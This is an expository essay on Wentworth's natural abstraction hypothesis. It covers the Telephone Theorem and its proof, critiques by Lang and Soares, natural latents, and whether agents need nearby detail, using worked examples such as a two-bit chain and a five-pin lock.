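# Information at a Distance and the Concepts That Acting Agents Need

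## The claim that concepts are summaries of what matters far away

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that the world has a limited set of good summaries and that many kinds of mind will come to use them. Its main proponent is John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. An abstraction here is a short description that stands in for a very long one. A water bottle contains roughly a mole of particles (about 6 × 10²³), but six numbers give its position and orientation, and a few more describe the state of the lid. The hypothesis is meant to explain why people think about bottles in terms of those numbers and ignore nearly everything else.

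In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Wentworth divides the natural abstraction hypothesis into three parts. First, many different minds, or at least many kinds of agent shaped by a selection pressure such as natural selection or neural network training, converge on roughly the same abstractions. Second, those abstractions are mostly the ones humans use. Third, they come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, because relatively little information about any small chunk of the universe reaches chunks far away.

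Part of the motivation for this claim is how quickly children learn words. A baby who hears the word "apple" once or twice, with an apple in view, can soon apply it to other apples. If a picture consists of a million bits, there are 2^1,000,000 possible pictures, and a learner who treated every way of sorting them into apples and non-apples as equally plausible would need about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. So the baby must start with a short list of things a word could mean. Natural abstractions would supply that list. But fast learning alone does not show that the list comes from the structure of the world, because human babies also share a brain design, which could narrow the options just as well.

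The claim matters for alignment because people care about trees, windows and one another, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. If AI systems form the same concepts as people, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside a network and state human wishes in terms of them.

### The terms the argument uses

A random variable is a quantity whose value an observer may not know, together with the probability of each value it could take. Examples are the result of a die roll and the voltage on a particular wire at noon.

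Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by learning the value of another. Suppose somebody rolls a fair die out of sight and calls out only "odd" or "even". Before the call there are six equally likely results, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits of uncertainty. Afterwards there are three, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so the mutual information between the call and the roll is exactly one bit.

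Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) illustrates the idea with a die of unknown bias. A long run of sixes makes another six look more likely, so the rolls carry information about each other. But an observer who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the run. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* gives the physical example of a turning gear. Given the gear's overall rotation, the rattling of atoms in one chunk of the metal is independent of the rattling in a chunk far from it.

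A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates two parts of a system, so that the parts are independent once you know the values of those variables. If Ann whispers a sentence to Ben and Ben whispers it to Carla, what Ben heard is the blanket. Once you know what he heard, Ann's original words don't help you guess what Carla heard.

Wentworth uses blankets to define "far away". He models the world as a large causal graph, a network in which each variable interacts directly only with its neighbours, and draws blankets around a chunk of it, one outside another, like nested spheres in space and time. Anything that gets from the chunk to the outside has to pass through every blanket. The blankets give an order from nearer to farther but not a distance in metres, because they can sit close together or far apart. Distance can also differ by direction. Filan's example is a house with two antennas,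 one beaming out *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. A receiver in the path of the first antenna gets the cartoon, while a neighbour off to the side gets neither signal.

Wentworth's usual example of why so little information gets through is a billiard table without friction. Each collision roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's direction. If errors in position grow at the same rate, an initial error of one nanometre reaches the width of a ball after about 26 collisions, and the early measurement no longer helps predict where the balls are. Wentworth's Telephone Theorem states what information can survive an unlimited number of such steps.

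### The predictive criterion of 2020

Wentworth had given the idea a mathematical form two years before the interview, in *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Take a variable X, and decide which other variables count as its neighbourhood. Everything outside the neighbourhood is far. A summary f(X) is a function of X that keeps some information and discards the rest, and the criterion is that it must carry everything X says about the far variables:

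P(far variables | f(X)) = P(far variables | X)

Somebody who knows only the summary f(X) then makes the same forecasts about far things as somebody who knows X completely. Equivalently, f(X) has as much mutual information with the far variables as X has. A full copy of X also meets this condition, so the summaries of interest are the smallest ones that meet it. Wentworth notes that one can add this requirement, but that the smallest summary may not be the easiest to compute with.

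His first example is someone typing "4+3" into a Python prompt, which runs commands one line at a time. Physically, the computation is a pattern of voltages and currents in metal and doped silicon. But the exact voltages in the processor's arithmetic unit affect nothing more than a few microns away, except through the numbers they encode. Many slightly different voltage patterns would put the same 7 on the screen. In this example, f(X) is the encoded number, and the screen counts as far away.

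In the second illustration, an astronomer predicts the Sun's path by treating other stars as point masses, keeping only each star's total mass and centre of mass. The equality above then fails, because a lopsided star pulls a little differently from a round one, so the criterion is approximate in practice. The error is roughly proportional to the square of the ratio of the star's radius to its distance. For a star of the Sun's size four light years away, it is less than one part in 10¹⁵. The approximation is worse at short distances. For example, the Earth's uneven mass measurably affects satellites in low orbit.

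How relevant X is to something far away can depend on other variables close to X. Wentworth mentions a program with a conditional that returns one of two variables. Suppose both are fair bits and a nearby switch, set by a coin toss, decides which one is returned. X gives one full bit of information about the output to an observer who knows that the switch points to X, and none to an observer who knows that it points to the other variable. Wentworth chooses to average over everything in the neighbourhood. By that measure X carries about 0.19 bits about the output, which is what an observer who does not know the switch's setting would get. If the switch instead decides whether the program returns X or its opposite, the averaged figure is zero. The criterion then permits a summary of X that discards X entirely, although anyone who can see the switch could use X to predict the output perfectly.

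### The objection from close work

A chip engineer, a surgeon and a cook all work with the nearby detail that the criterion averages over. The person reading the screen needs only the digits that the voltages in the arithmetic unit represent, but the engineer who has to find out why the chip returns 8 when it runs hot needs the voltages themselves. The surgeon's success may depend on where a blood vessel runs in this one patient, and the cook's on whether the butter in this pan has begun to brown. Very little of that detail has effects far away, yet these people have concepts for it and teach them to apprentices. Nearby detail can also matter unexpectedly at a distance. A reader of *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* gave the example of row hammer, a fault in memory chips in which rapid repeated access to one row of cells disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows and can flip the bits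 stored there. A programmer who had good reason to ignore electric charge then ends up with wrong data. If agents form concepts because they need them to succeed, and if they often succeed or fail at close range, a criterion based only on far variables will miss some of the concepts they need.

Wentworth's remark in the AXRP interview could begin a reply. He says that if something optimises only a one-centimetre cube of the world, people mostly do not care about it, except for its effects on things further away. An agent that wants to affect those things can do so only through whatever travels that far. This has some force, since the surgeon does aim at something distant, a patient who is well next year. But it concerns which outcomes people care about, and the surgeon still has to find the vessel. Wentworth's 2020 post also contains a separate criterion for interventions, intended for planning,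 which is more directly relevant to the difficulty than the predictive one.

### Two ways for the claim to fail

The hypothesis that an agent's concepts are the far-reaching summaries available in its environment could be wrong in two ways. Agents might use many concepts whose content does not travel far; this is the objection from close work. They might also ignore much of the information that does travel far. Evidence of one failure is not evidence of the other, and a defence against one may not address the other.

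Most of the published debate has been about ignored information. One critique, *Abstractions are not Natural*, argues that when two systems share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike, and that systems with different senses, surroundings, physical limits or goals will have different abstractions. For example, a system with a camera that records only black and white will not develop a concept of blue from what it records.

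Wentworth replied that any given environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Highly capable, general-purpose agents use nearly all of them, and weaker or narrower agents use a subset. His example is infrared, ultraviolet and radio waves, which reached people unseen throughout history and became useful concepts as human capabilities grew. He allows that a mind could do without natural abstractions by simulating the world particle by particle, but this would take an exponentially large amount of computation. He expects reasoning that is both correct and computationally efficient to use the natural set.

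This is a reasonable answer to the charge of ignored information, but it depends heavily on what "capable" means. Wentworth accepts that it would be a classic refutation if agents with fairly general abilities but different goals and constraints failed to converge. We would have to judge those abilities without looking at which concepts the agents learned, because otherwise any agent that misses a natural abstraction is by definition not capable enough yet.

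His answer does not help with the cook and the surgeon. The claim that weaker agents use a subset of the natural abstractions means that everything in C also lies in N, so a working concept of near detail would be a counterexample. Greater capability does not obviously remove such counterexamples, since a better surgeon probably has more concepts of this sort.

### All concepts, most concepts, or some

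Wentworth's statements of the hypothesis vary in how much they claim, which affects how easily a counterexample can refute it. The 2020 post describes abstraction in practice as keeping what is relevant to far-away things and "throwing out everything else". On its face, this unqualified description covers all abstractions, so a single well-established concept of near detail would refute it.

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 plan for testing the hypothesis, is harder to classify. It has three sub-claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system can hold the information relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries "are the abstractions used by humans" in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately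 the same summaries. The human-compatibility claim again has no qualifier, but elsewhere the plan limits it to most of people's high-level concepts. Wentworth likewise writes in lecture slides that "most human concepts work this way".

The claim is also limited to most concepts in the AXRP interview, where the second part holds "for the most part" and the third is qualified with "mostly". Wentworth adds there that human concepts need not always match the natural boundaries. He also acknowledges that the account in terms of information at a distance does not handle mathematical ideas such as the group (a set with a well-behaved operation for combining its members) at all, though they seem to him clearly natural. A claim about most concepts can be true despite such exceptions, but it is harder to test because the result depends on which concepts one counts. Counting the nouns in a dictionary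 might favour the hypothesis, while counting the distinctions a carpenter draws in an hour of work might not.

Wentworth and Lorell make the weakest claim, which is about natural latents. A natural latent is a variable that makes chosen parts of a system independent of each other and that an observer can recover from any of several parts. Their standard example is temperature. In a gas at equilibrium, every sizeable chunk yields nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of well-separated chunks are approximately independent. They prove that if two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and each agent's concepts account for all the dependence between those parts, then a natural latent in one agent's model is a function of the concepts in the other's. They point out that many systems have no natural latent, and they expect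 a variety of minds to use natural latents often, "when they exist". Because this claim covers only some concepts, browning butter is not a counterexample to it.

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a May 2026 post and the most recent challenge, accepts much of the convergence among learners but disputes its cause. It separates the idea that the world supports small summaries useful in many contexts from the idea that many learners converge on them. Sharks and dolphins have similar bodies because both have to move fast through water, but also because both inherited a backbone; squid, which have none, hunt in the same sea with a different shape. Concepts might likewise be shared among learners under similar pressures and liable to diverge when the pressures change. If so, agreement between minds, or between neural networks as in the related Platonic Representation Hypothesis, would not show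 that the shared concepts are summaries of what matters far away. Wentworth grants in the AXRP interview that good performance alone does not force agreement, because a system could encrypt everything on the way in, decrypt it on the way out and still behave optimally. He looks to robustness for the missing constraint, and expects that strategies which keep working when the data change a little will favour natural abstractions.

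## What the Telephone Theorem proves and what it leaves out

In the party game Telephone, players whisper a message down a line. The words rarely reach the last player intact, but that player can often still guess how long the original message was. Wentworth's post *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) uses the game as a model of how information moves through the physical world, and identifies which parts of a message can last through an endless line of players.

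The original message is M₀, the version the first listener hears is M₁, the next is M₂, and so on. These form a Markov chain, which means each version depends on the earlier ones only through the version just before it. In the physical case, M₀ is the detailed state of some chunk of the world, and M₁, M₂ and the rest are the blankets around it, each outside the one before.

The mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ never increases as n grows, so it approaches a limit. By the theorem, any information that remains in the limit is carried by quantities that are equal in adjacent layers. Wentworth calls this a deterministic constraint, meaning that a function fₙ of one layer always has the same value as a function fₙ₊₁ of the next. If every player passes on a message exactly as long as the one they heard, then length is such a quantity, and the last player can recover the length of the original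 message however many players there are.

### The proof in four steps

1. Information about the source never increases. The information that layers n and n+1 jointly hold about M₀ splits up in two ways: I(M₀; Mₙ) + I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁ | Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) + I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁). The second term on the left is zero, because in a Markov chain the later layer adds nothing once you know the earlier one. So the loss from one layer to the next equals I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁), which cannot be negative. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality.

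2. A quantity that never rises and never drops below zero must approach a limit, provided that it starts out finite. The losses therefore shrink towards zero.

3. Suppose a step loses nothing at all. Then somebody who knows Mₙ₊₁ learns nothing more about M₀ from Mₙ, and the Markov property already gives the same result with the layers swapped. So P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for any values of the two layers that can occur together.

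4. Let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for P(M₀ | Mₙ), the forecast about the source that an observer of layer n should make. By step 3, fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, which is the deterministic constraint. The forecast also keeps everything the layer reveals about the source, so an observer can remember the forecast and forget the rest of the layer.

Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023) gives a rigorous proof, for variables with finitely many possible values, that a step loses no information if and only if matching functions of this kind exist. In most real chains, every step loses a little information, so the forecasts from neighbouring layers differ slightly and the match becomes exact only in the limit.

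Lang said the mathematics seemed close to a tautology, although he had not found the proof trivial. To predict M₀ you need only your best forecast of M₀, and a finite amount of information cannot keep shrinking at a steady rate forever. The theorem guarantees that a summary exists, namely the forecast, but it gives no method for recognising that forecast as a temperature, a pressure or a length. Lang did not know how anyone would find such quantities in general.

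Wentworth wanted the theorem because computing information at a distance by brute force is hopeless for large systems, as his September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* explains. Even listing how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on the patches in another part would take space that grows exponentially with the number of patches. Looking for quantities that match between layers means solving equations, which is still hard but more manageable. He had found the matching condition two and a half months earlier but dropped it because it seemed to apply only to systems without randomness.

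### A toaster, a box of gas and some string

Suppose you measure a toaster's temperature with a thermometer some distance away. The toaster's temperature is the message M₀, and successive layers of air transmit it. The message changes form on the way because the air is cooler than the toaster. If the air were always 40 degrees cooler at 10 centimetres and 70 degrees cooler at 20 centimetres, adding 40 to the first reading and 70 to the second would give the same number. Those two corrections are the functions f₁ and f₂, which are different functions but give matching values. Small air currents also add unpredictable noise that no correction can remove.

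In the box of gas, the layers are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. As on the billiard table, collisions amplify tiny uncertainties, which here include quantum ones. Energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay the same from snapshot to snapshot, so they carry the information that lasts. The other information is lost only because of the uncertainty. If the molecules followed exact classical laws, someone who recorded a snapshot with infinite precision could calculate the motion backwards and recover everything about M₀.

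Nate Soares (2023) explains the appeal of this example in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research*. An observer who knew the starting state precisely enough and had enough computing power could predict the velocity of a particular particle after a very long time. Any other observer, even a superintelligence, can do no better than the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard spread of molecular velocities at a given temperature. So even a superintelligence would have to use the concept of energy in some form. The hope is that the concepts of trees and windows are a little like energy in this respect.

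Information can also last without an exact match at any layer. In Wentworth's example, you cut two new pieces of string to the length of an original, with a small random error in each, and throw the original away. Then you copy each new piece twice, and so on. No string exactly matches the one it was copied from, but the average length in each generation gets closer to the average in the one before, because independent errors cancel out. If a single cut typically errs by 1 millimetre, the average shifts by only about 0.02 millimetres between the tenth and eleventh generations. Even after endless copying, the average is typically within about 1 millimetre of the original length.

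The 2021 update states the theorem more strongly: "all information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run". This is misleading about the string, because some information about the original length disappears, the rest survives, and no quantity is exactly the same in any two generations.

### Two bits and a curve

A small example shows how information falls towards its limit. The source consists of two independent fair bits, A and B. Each layer copies A perfectly and copies B but flips it with probability 0.1. After n layers, the copy of B differs from the original with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2, which determines the total information that remains about the source.

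| Steps from the source | Chance that the copy of B is right | Bits about the source | Bits above the limit | Curve (one square is 0.1 bit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 | 1.00 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| 1 | 90% | 1.53 | 0.53 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| 2 | 82% | 1.32 | 0.32 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| 3 | 76% | 1.20 | 0.20 | ■■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| 4 | 70% | 1.12 | 0.12 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ |
| 5 | 66% | 1.08 | 0.08 | ■■■■■■■■■■■ |
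| 10 | 55% | 1.01 | 0.01 | ■■■■■■■■■■ |

The right-hand column is an information-by-distance curve, a plot of how much information about a system remains as the receiver moves away. It drops steeply at first and then flattens out at one bit, the information about A. As the proof requires, every layer gives the same certain answer about A, and the forecasts about B settle at 50% whatever the observer sees. An observer who sees a 1 in the place of B should be 90% sure after one step that the original was a 1, 82% after two and 55% after ten.

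Near detail is the part of the curve above its limit. It is available to an agent at the source and fades with distance. Suppose the near detail is B, and an agent's task is to name B correctly. The agent succeeds every time at the source, about two times in three from five steps away, and about half the time from very far away. A, the summary that survives in the limit, doesn't help with this task at any distance. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes only which information lasts, regardless of what an agent needs.

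### How much can survive

The theorem puts no bound on how much information survives. The limit can be zero, but if both bits travelled perfectly, the curve would stay flat at two. When servers copy a film file from one to another with good error correction, billions of bits survive any number of copies, and each one is a deterministic constraint.

The argument for natural abstractions works only if the surviving part is small, since it is supposed to explain how a mind can get by with a few numbers per object. Wentworth once cited the theorem as support for this, writing that distant parts of a large system interact only through a relatively low-dimensional summary (one made of few numbers). He later conceded that this was too strong. Based on intuitions from physics, he had assumed that "deterministic" practically implied "low-dimensional", which he now considers arguably false in general.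 The implication may still hold for most things in our universe, as it does for a gas, but the evidence for that has to come from studying those things.

Wentworth's more recent writing treats the theorem as one piece of a larger argument. The Telephone Theorem does not show that information which travels far has approximately a certain form, or that this form breaks up into terms that each involve only a few variables. In *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025), Wentworth writes that a more complete account based on the structure of the environment might show both.

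### Lang's objection

Wentworth thought the theorem showed the form of the summaries behind most human abstractions. Lang questioned this inference in a comment on *The Telephone Theorem*.

Wentworth's claim is about an agent that can observe the objects around it, wants to predict many different things far away, and would like to replace the detail of each nearby object with a short summary. The theorem has a single fixed target, M₀, which an observer predicts from layers further and further away. The summary fₙ therefore summarizes the distant layer Mₙ and is meant to preserve what that layer reveals about M₀. The agent, by contrast, needs summaries of nearby objects that work for many distant targets, each of which may depend on a different detail. Lang concluded that it was unclear whether such an agent could throw away any information about nearby objects, though he allowed that he might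 have misunderstood the post.

A box with a thousand switches shows why the number of targets matters. A wire runs from each switch to a different town and carries that switch's position perfectly. A chain that follows any single wire has a limit of one bit, but an agent at the box that wants to predict events in every town has to track all thousand switches. Wentworth's blankets can include all the wires at once, which makes the limit a thousand bits. That is correct, but it doesn't let the agent discard anything.

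Having many objects nearby causes a separate difficulty, similar to the earlier case of the switch that reverses a program's output. Suppose a distant lamp lights up when two fair coins show the same face. An agent that summarised its surroundings one object at a time would discard both coins, because neither coin alone carries any information about the lamp. A chain that starts from the pair correctly gives one bit, but the theorem doesn't specify which objects to group.

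Part of the gap is easy to close. For a single source inside nested blankets, a summary of M₀ that is enough to predict layer n is also enough to predict every layer beyond it, because any information about M₀ that reaches those layers has to pass through layer n. An agent could therefore choose a distance and keep only the information that matters from there outwards, which suggests using separate summaries for different distances.

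But in the two-bit example, the smallest summary of the source that gives exact forecasts is the whole source at every finite distance, and it shrinks to A only in the limit. Ten steps out, the chance that the copy of B is a 1 is still about 55% if the original was a 1 and about 45% if it was a 0, so an exact forecast for layer ten requires B. The same holds after a thousand steps, though the difference is then far too small to measure. An agent that drops B at any finite distance has to accept some error, and how much it can tolerate depends on what it is trying to do. I think this makes Lang's objection stronger than his tentative wording suggests.

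### Finite distances

The theorem in its original form describes only what happens infinitely far away, but agents live at finite distances. Air currents add noise to every layer around the toaster, so information about its temperature also fades to nothing in the limit, where the temperature is as irrelevant as the motion of a single atom in the heating element. Yet temperature is the kind of quantity that natural abstractions should include.

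Soares complained that the theorem covers only the infinite case, and that its conclusion there is not the limit of anything sensible about finite cases. His detailed counterexamples concern a related result of Wentworth's about infinitely many variables. In one, the information in the infinite system differs from the limit of the information in ever larger finite systems. Soares asked what such a result could teach anyone about windows, since there are only finitely many of them. He thought somebody could probably repair the mathematics and wanted to see it done. In reply, Wentworth acknowledged underestimating how hard it would be to extend his results to finite approximations. He agreed with other critics that finite approximations are clearly the right approach, and said he had kept his proofs informal partly because he did not yet know how best to handle such approximations.

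Two chains with the same limit can differ in what an agent at a finite distance has reason to track. If each step in the two-bit example flips B with probability 0.001 instead of 0.1, the limit is still one bit. But after a hundred steps, the total is about 1.56 bits and the copy of B is right 91% of the time, whereas almost nothing about B is left at that distance in the original chain. An agent a hundred steps away therefore has good reason to keep track of B in the modified chain, but no reason to in the original.

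The proof does limit how many steps in a finite chain can lose a given amount of information. If the source has two bits, the chain can lose at most two bits in total, so at most 20 steps can each lose a tenth of a bit or more. But those steps can come anywhere in the chain. For example, a letter in a sealed envelope may lose no information for a century and then lose all of it in a fire.

*The Plan* (Wentworth, 2025) restates the theorem for ordinary distances as the claim that information that travels over a nontrivial time or distance must be approximately conserved. This is closer to what an agent needs, but it leaves open how far "nontrivial" is and how good the approximation has to be. The later work on natural latents handles approximation more directly, an ability that Wentworth and Lorell describe as a major piece that had been missing. The conditions for a natural latent apply to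 a finite number of chosen parts of a system, so no limit is needed, and small violations of the conditions lead to small errors in the conclusions.

Wentworth does not know how to generate a realistic sample of the fine detail in a small neighbourhood from a summary of everything relevant at long range, and he still lists this among his open problems. It would first require a realistic sample of the neighbourhood's boundary, which he also does not know how to get.

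### Asking again

The receiver in the theorem only listens, but in ordinary life a person who misses a word can ask the speaker to repeat it, perhaps a week later, and people sometimes rediscover ideas that others had lost. Information then seems to vanish from several layers and come back, which the proof rules out. The conflict disappears when each layer is a true blanket, which includes everything that crosses it. Here that includes the speaker's memory, which held the message all along.

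A curve for a single channel can greatly understate what an agent can find out. In the original two-bit example, an agent ten steps from the source that guesses the value of B from the copy it receives is right 55% of the time. If the source keeps the original B and answers requests, the agent can ask for fresh copies through the same ten noisy steps and go with the majority. As with the string, many poor copies together carry more information than one, and about 140 independent copies are enough to make the agent right 90% of the time.

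Agents can also carry detail outward, for example by writing it down, which makes more information available to everyone further away. An agent that can ask about B does not need to store its value in advance, but it must know that B exists, where to find it and when it is worth asking about. So the agent may need a concept of B even at a distance where almost no information about B's value reaches it unless it asks.

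## Acting on distant things through nearby detail

Wentworth's account of agency includes a reply to the objection from close work. An agent is usually pictured as a boundary with observations coming in and actions going out. The actions optimise something, meaning that they push it towards a narrow range of outcomes. But a rock also fits this picture. We can draw a boundary around it, count its effects on its surroundings as actions, and say that it optimises those actions, since it always does exactly what it does. In 2022 Wentworth proposed excluding such cases by requiring an agent to optimise things far away from itself. A person left in a messy room may tidy it, but a rock in the corner makes no difference to the rest of the room.

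"Far away" means the same here as in the Telephone Theorem. Someone who plans a party acts days before it, and the layers in between are snapshots of the world at successive times. A reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, also acts well before the reward arrives. Only a summary of what the planner does today still matters on the night of the party. Wentworth's remark about the one-centimetre cube in the AXRP interview leads to the same point, that abstractions are "the only channel" an agent has to distant things.

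Wentworth then redefines an agent's actions and observations as the contents of the summary that passes between it and those distant things. Molecules in a person's hair bump into air molecules, but this does not count as acting, because almost none of it affects anything far away. Where one draws the agent's boundary also matters less under this definition. A driver who comes to feel that the car is part of their body is still the same agent, because roughly the same information reaches distant things whether the boundary is the driver's skin or the car's bumper. Adam Shimi, who had first suggested to Wentworth that optimisation far away might be important, worried that this definition assumes the agent already has the right concepts.

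Wentworth compares optimisation at a distance to a phased array, a group of small antennas that a controller times so that their waves add up to a single beam. Many small actions, spread over space and time, can likewise add up to one distant effect. But the comparison also illustrates the objection, because the controller must time every antenna to within a fraction of a wave, even though only the beam's strength and message affect a distant receiver. If 100 identical antennas transmit in step, the receiver gets 10,000 times the power that one antenna would deliver. If their timing is random, it gets only 100 times as much on average, so errors in nearby detail remove 99% of the distant effect.

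### A criterion for planning

In *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, Wentworth gave planning a separate criterion from prediction. Prediction depends on what X reveals about far variables, while planning depends on what would happen to those variables if somebody changed X. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014) use a barometer in *Visual Causal Feature Learning* to illustrate how the two can differ. The barometer's reading predicts the weather very well, but moving the needle does not improve the weather. The notation do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to the value x from outside, without changing whatever normally determines it.

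Wentworth's criterion for interventions is

P(far variables | do(f(X) = f\*), do(S = s\*)) = P(far variables | do(X = x\*), do(S = s\*))

for every value x\* whose summary f(x\*) is f\*. S stands for any far variables that the planner also intends to set. The expression do(f(X) = f\*) means setting X to any value that has the summary f\*, and the equation requires that all such values have the same distant effects. His example is a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The driver needs to reach the highway by noon and can work out the streets later, because every way of reaching it by noon has the same consequences for the rest of the trip. S is there because the driver may also choose between routes within Los Angeles, and the summary has to remain correct whichever one they choose.

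A criterion for action usually keeps less near detail than a criterion for prediction. Chalupka and colleagues show this with artificial images that may contain a vertical bar, a horizontal bar, both or neither. A hidden coin toss decides whether there is a vertical bar, and the same toss makes some behaviour more likely. A second toss decides whether there is a horizontal bar, and seeing that bar also makes the behaviour more likely. Both bars therefore predict the behaviour, and a predictive summary has to distinguish all four kinds of image. But painting a vertical bar onto an image does not affect the behaviour, because it does not change the first toss. A summary for somebody who wants to influence the behaviour only needs to record whether there is a horizontal bar.

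Their Causal Coarsening Theorem generalises the example. In almost all cases, two images that give the same forecast also have the same effect, so merging classes of the predictive summary gives the causal one. Exceptions require exact numerical coincidences. The theorem covers a single target and no interventions on other far variables, so it does not settle how Wentworth's two criteria compare in general. Still, it gives little reason to hope that moving from prediction to action will restore the detail that the cook and the surgeon use.

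*The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024) develops a related idea for compressing a variable X into a smaller variable T. T has to preserve X's control over an outcome Y, so that a planner can use T in place of X to reason about which interventions to perform.

After choosing an intervention, the planner still has to carry it out. Wentworth's criterion guarantees that any X with the right summary will do, but it gives no method for finding one. In the San Francisco example this hardly matters, because many routes reach the highway by noon. The bacterium *E. coli*, which Wentworth describes in the AXRP interview, has an even easier task. It keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and when the concentration falls it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. This quickly brings a whole tray of bacteria to a sugar cube.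 Each bacterium needs little more than the trend in the sugar concentration, which is information from the distant cube, and it needs no map of the water in between. The reply works well for agents like this, in surroundings where most ways of acting succeed.

### From a distant goal to a value on actions

Let u(X) be the value that an agent places on each possible state X of some distant thing, and let A be its action now. The distant goal then gives each action a value of its own:

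u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)]

Here E is the average over everything the agent is uncertain about. Dynamic programming calculates it by working backward from X. For each state of the last layer before X, it averages the values of the states of X that could follow, weighted by their probabilities. It then does the same for the layer before that, and continues back to the action. An agent that picks the action with the highest u′ does exactly as well as one that reasons about X directly.

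Wentworth first used this calculation to argue against Shimi's suggestion. If every distant goal has a nearby equivalent, defining agents by distant goals seems pointless. He later answered that the equivalence holds in only one direction. Every distant goal can be restated as a value on actions, but many values on actions do not come from any distant goal. The rock's supposed goal of doing whatever it does could be one of these. He added that he had not yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance and others do not.

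This preserves the definition of an agent, but the formula also shows that u′ can depend on nearby detail even when u does not. If the agent observes a nearby fact O before acting, the value of an action A is E[u(X) | do(A), O]. The best action can therefore depend on O, even if the agent doesn't care about O for its own sake.

### A lock with five pins

An ordinary house lock contains a row of spring-loaded pins. Each cut in the key lifts one pin, and the lock turns only if every pin is at the right height. With five pins and six possible depths for each, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible keys, so specifying one takes log₂ 7,776 ≈ 12.9 bits. A contributor to the forum thread *total possible key combinations* gives the same count for a five-pin Kwikset lock, but adds that it includes some patterns that can't be cut. The true number is therefore a little lower, but 7,776 is close enough for this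 example.

People in the street need to know at most whether the door is open or shut, which is one bit. Suppose the agent's goal is equally simple, with u = 1 if the door is open and u = 0 if it is shut. If the lock's code is 13264, then u′ is 1 for a key with those five depths and 0 for the other 7,775 keys. At the house next door, where the code is 52431, u is the same function but u′ is 1 for a different key. An agent that knows nothing about the code gives every key the same value, 1/7,776, so it has no reason to cut one pattern instead of another.

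| Pins whose depth the agent knows | Bits known about the code | Keys still possible | Chance that the first key opens the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 7,776 | 0.013% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 1,296 | 0.077% |
| 2 | 5.2 | 216 | 0.46% |
| 3 | 7.8 | 36 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 6 | 17% |
| 5 | 12.9 | 1 | 100% |

Each extra bit of nearby detail doubles the agent's chance of success. An agent that knows four of the five pins still fails to get in five times out of six.

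If X is the shape of the key and the lock is part of its neighbourhood, Wentworth's predictive criterion and his criterion for interventions both let a summary discard the shape. Nearly everybody who puts a key into a front door has the right key, so doors open for keys of every shape, and an observer can predict the result just as well without looking at the shape. If somebody instead cuts a key at random, the chance of success, averaged over all the locks it might be tried in, is 1/7,776 whatever the shape. The two forecasts are very different, but neither depends on the shape. Averaging over nearby variables has therefore removed the detail that the locksmith works with.

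Treating the key and the lock together as X works better, because the summary is then a single bit, whether the key fits, which correctly predicts the effect on the door. But do(f(X) = fits) specifies only that the locksmith should make a key that fits, without specifying its shape. Working out such details is the locksmith's whole job, so they can't be left for later as they could in the drive to Los Angeles.

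An agent can sometimes make up for missing knowledge by taking more time. It could cut all 7,776 keys and try them one by one, which would take nearly eleven hours on average at ten seconds a key, not counting the cutting. Once a key opened the door, the agent would know the code anyway.

### What a goal is about and what an agent must track

Wentworth's reply is about goals. If only a summary of an agent's actions reaches distant things, the agent cannot control anything there that the summary leaves out. For example, it would be pointless for someone planning a party to aim for one air molecule to be in a particular position in the room that night. This limits which outcomes an agent can usefully pursue, and it suggests that very different agents could have goals about the same sort of variables. But an agent may need to keep track of more than those variables to reach its goals.

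Research on incentives already has separate terms for these two roles. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) adopts the distinction between intervention incentives and observation incentives from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues. An agent has an intervention incentive for a variable if it could get more of what it values by setting that variable freely. It has an observation incentive if it could do better by seeing the variable before deciding. In the lock example, the agent has an intervention incentive for the door because it would gain from being able to open it at will. It has an observation incentive for the code because seeing the code raises its chance of success on the first attempt from 1/7,776 to 1.

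The agent also has an intervention incentive for the code, since a locksmith who already has a key can change the pins to fit it. But the agent still needs near detail, because the lock and the key have to match, and whoever alters one needs to know the other.

Wentworth's movable boundary suggests another defence. Perhaps the hand, the key and the lock should all count as part of the agent, as the car did for the driver. Opening the door would then be a single action, and the code would be internal, like the signals that contract a muscle. This fairly describes someone coming home with their own key, who never thinks about the cuts, but it doesn't help a locksmith who has just arrived with a blank key. Wherever we draw the boundary, some part of the enlarged agent has to acquire 12.9 bits about the lock, and the locksmith does this by measuring pins and thinking about depths.

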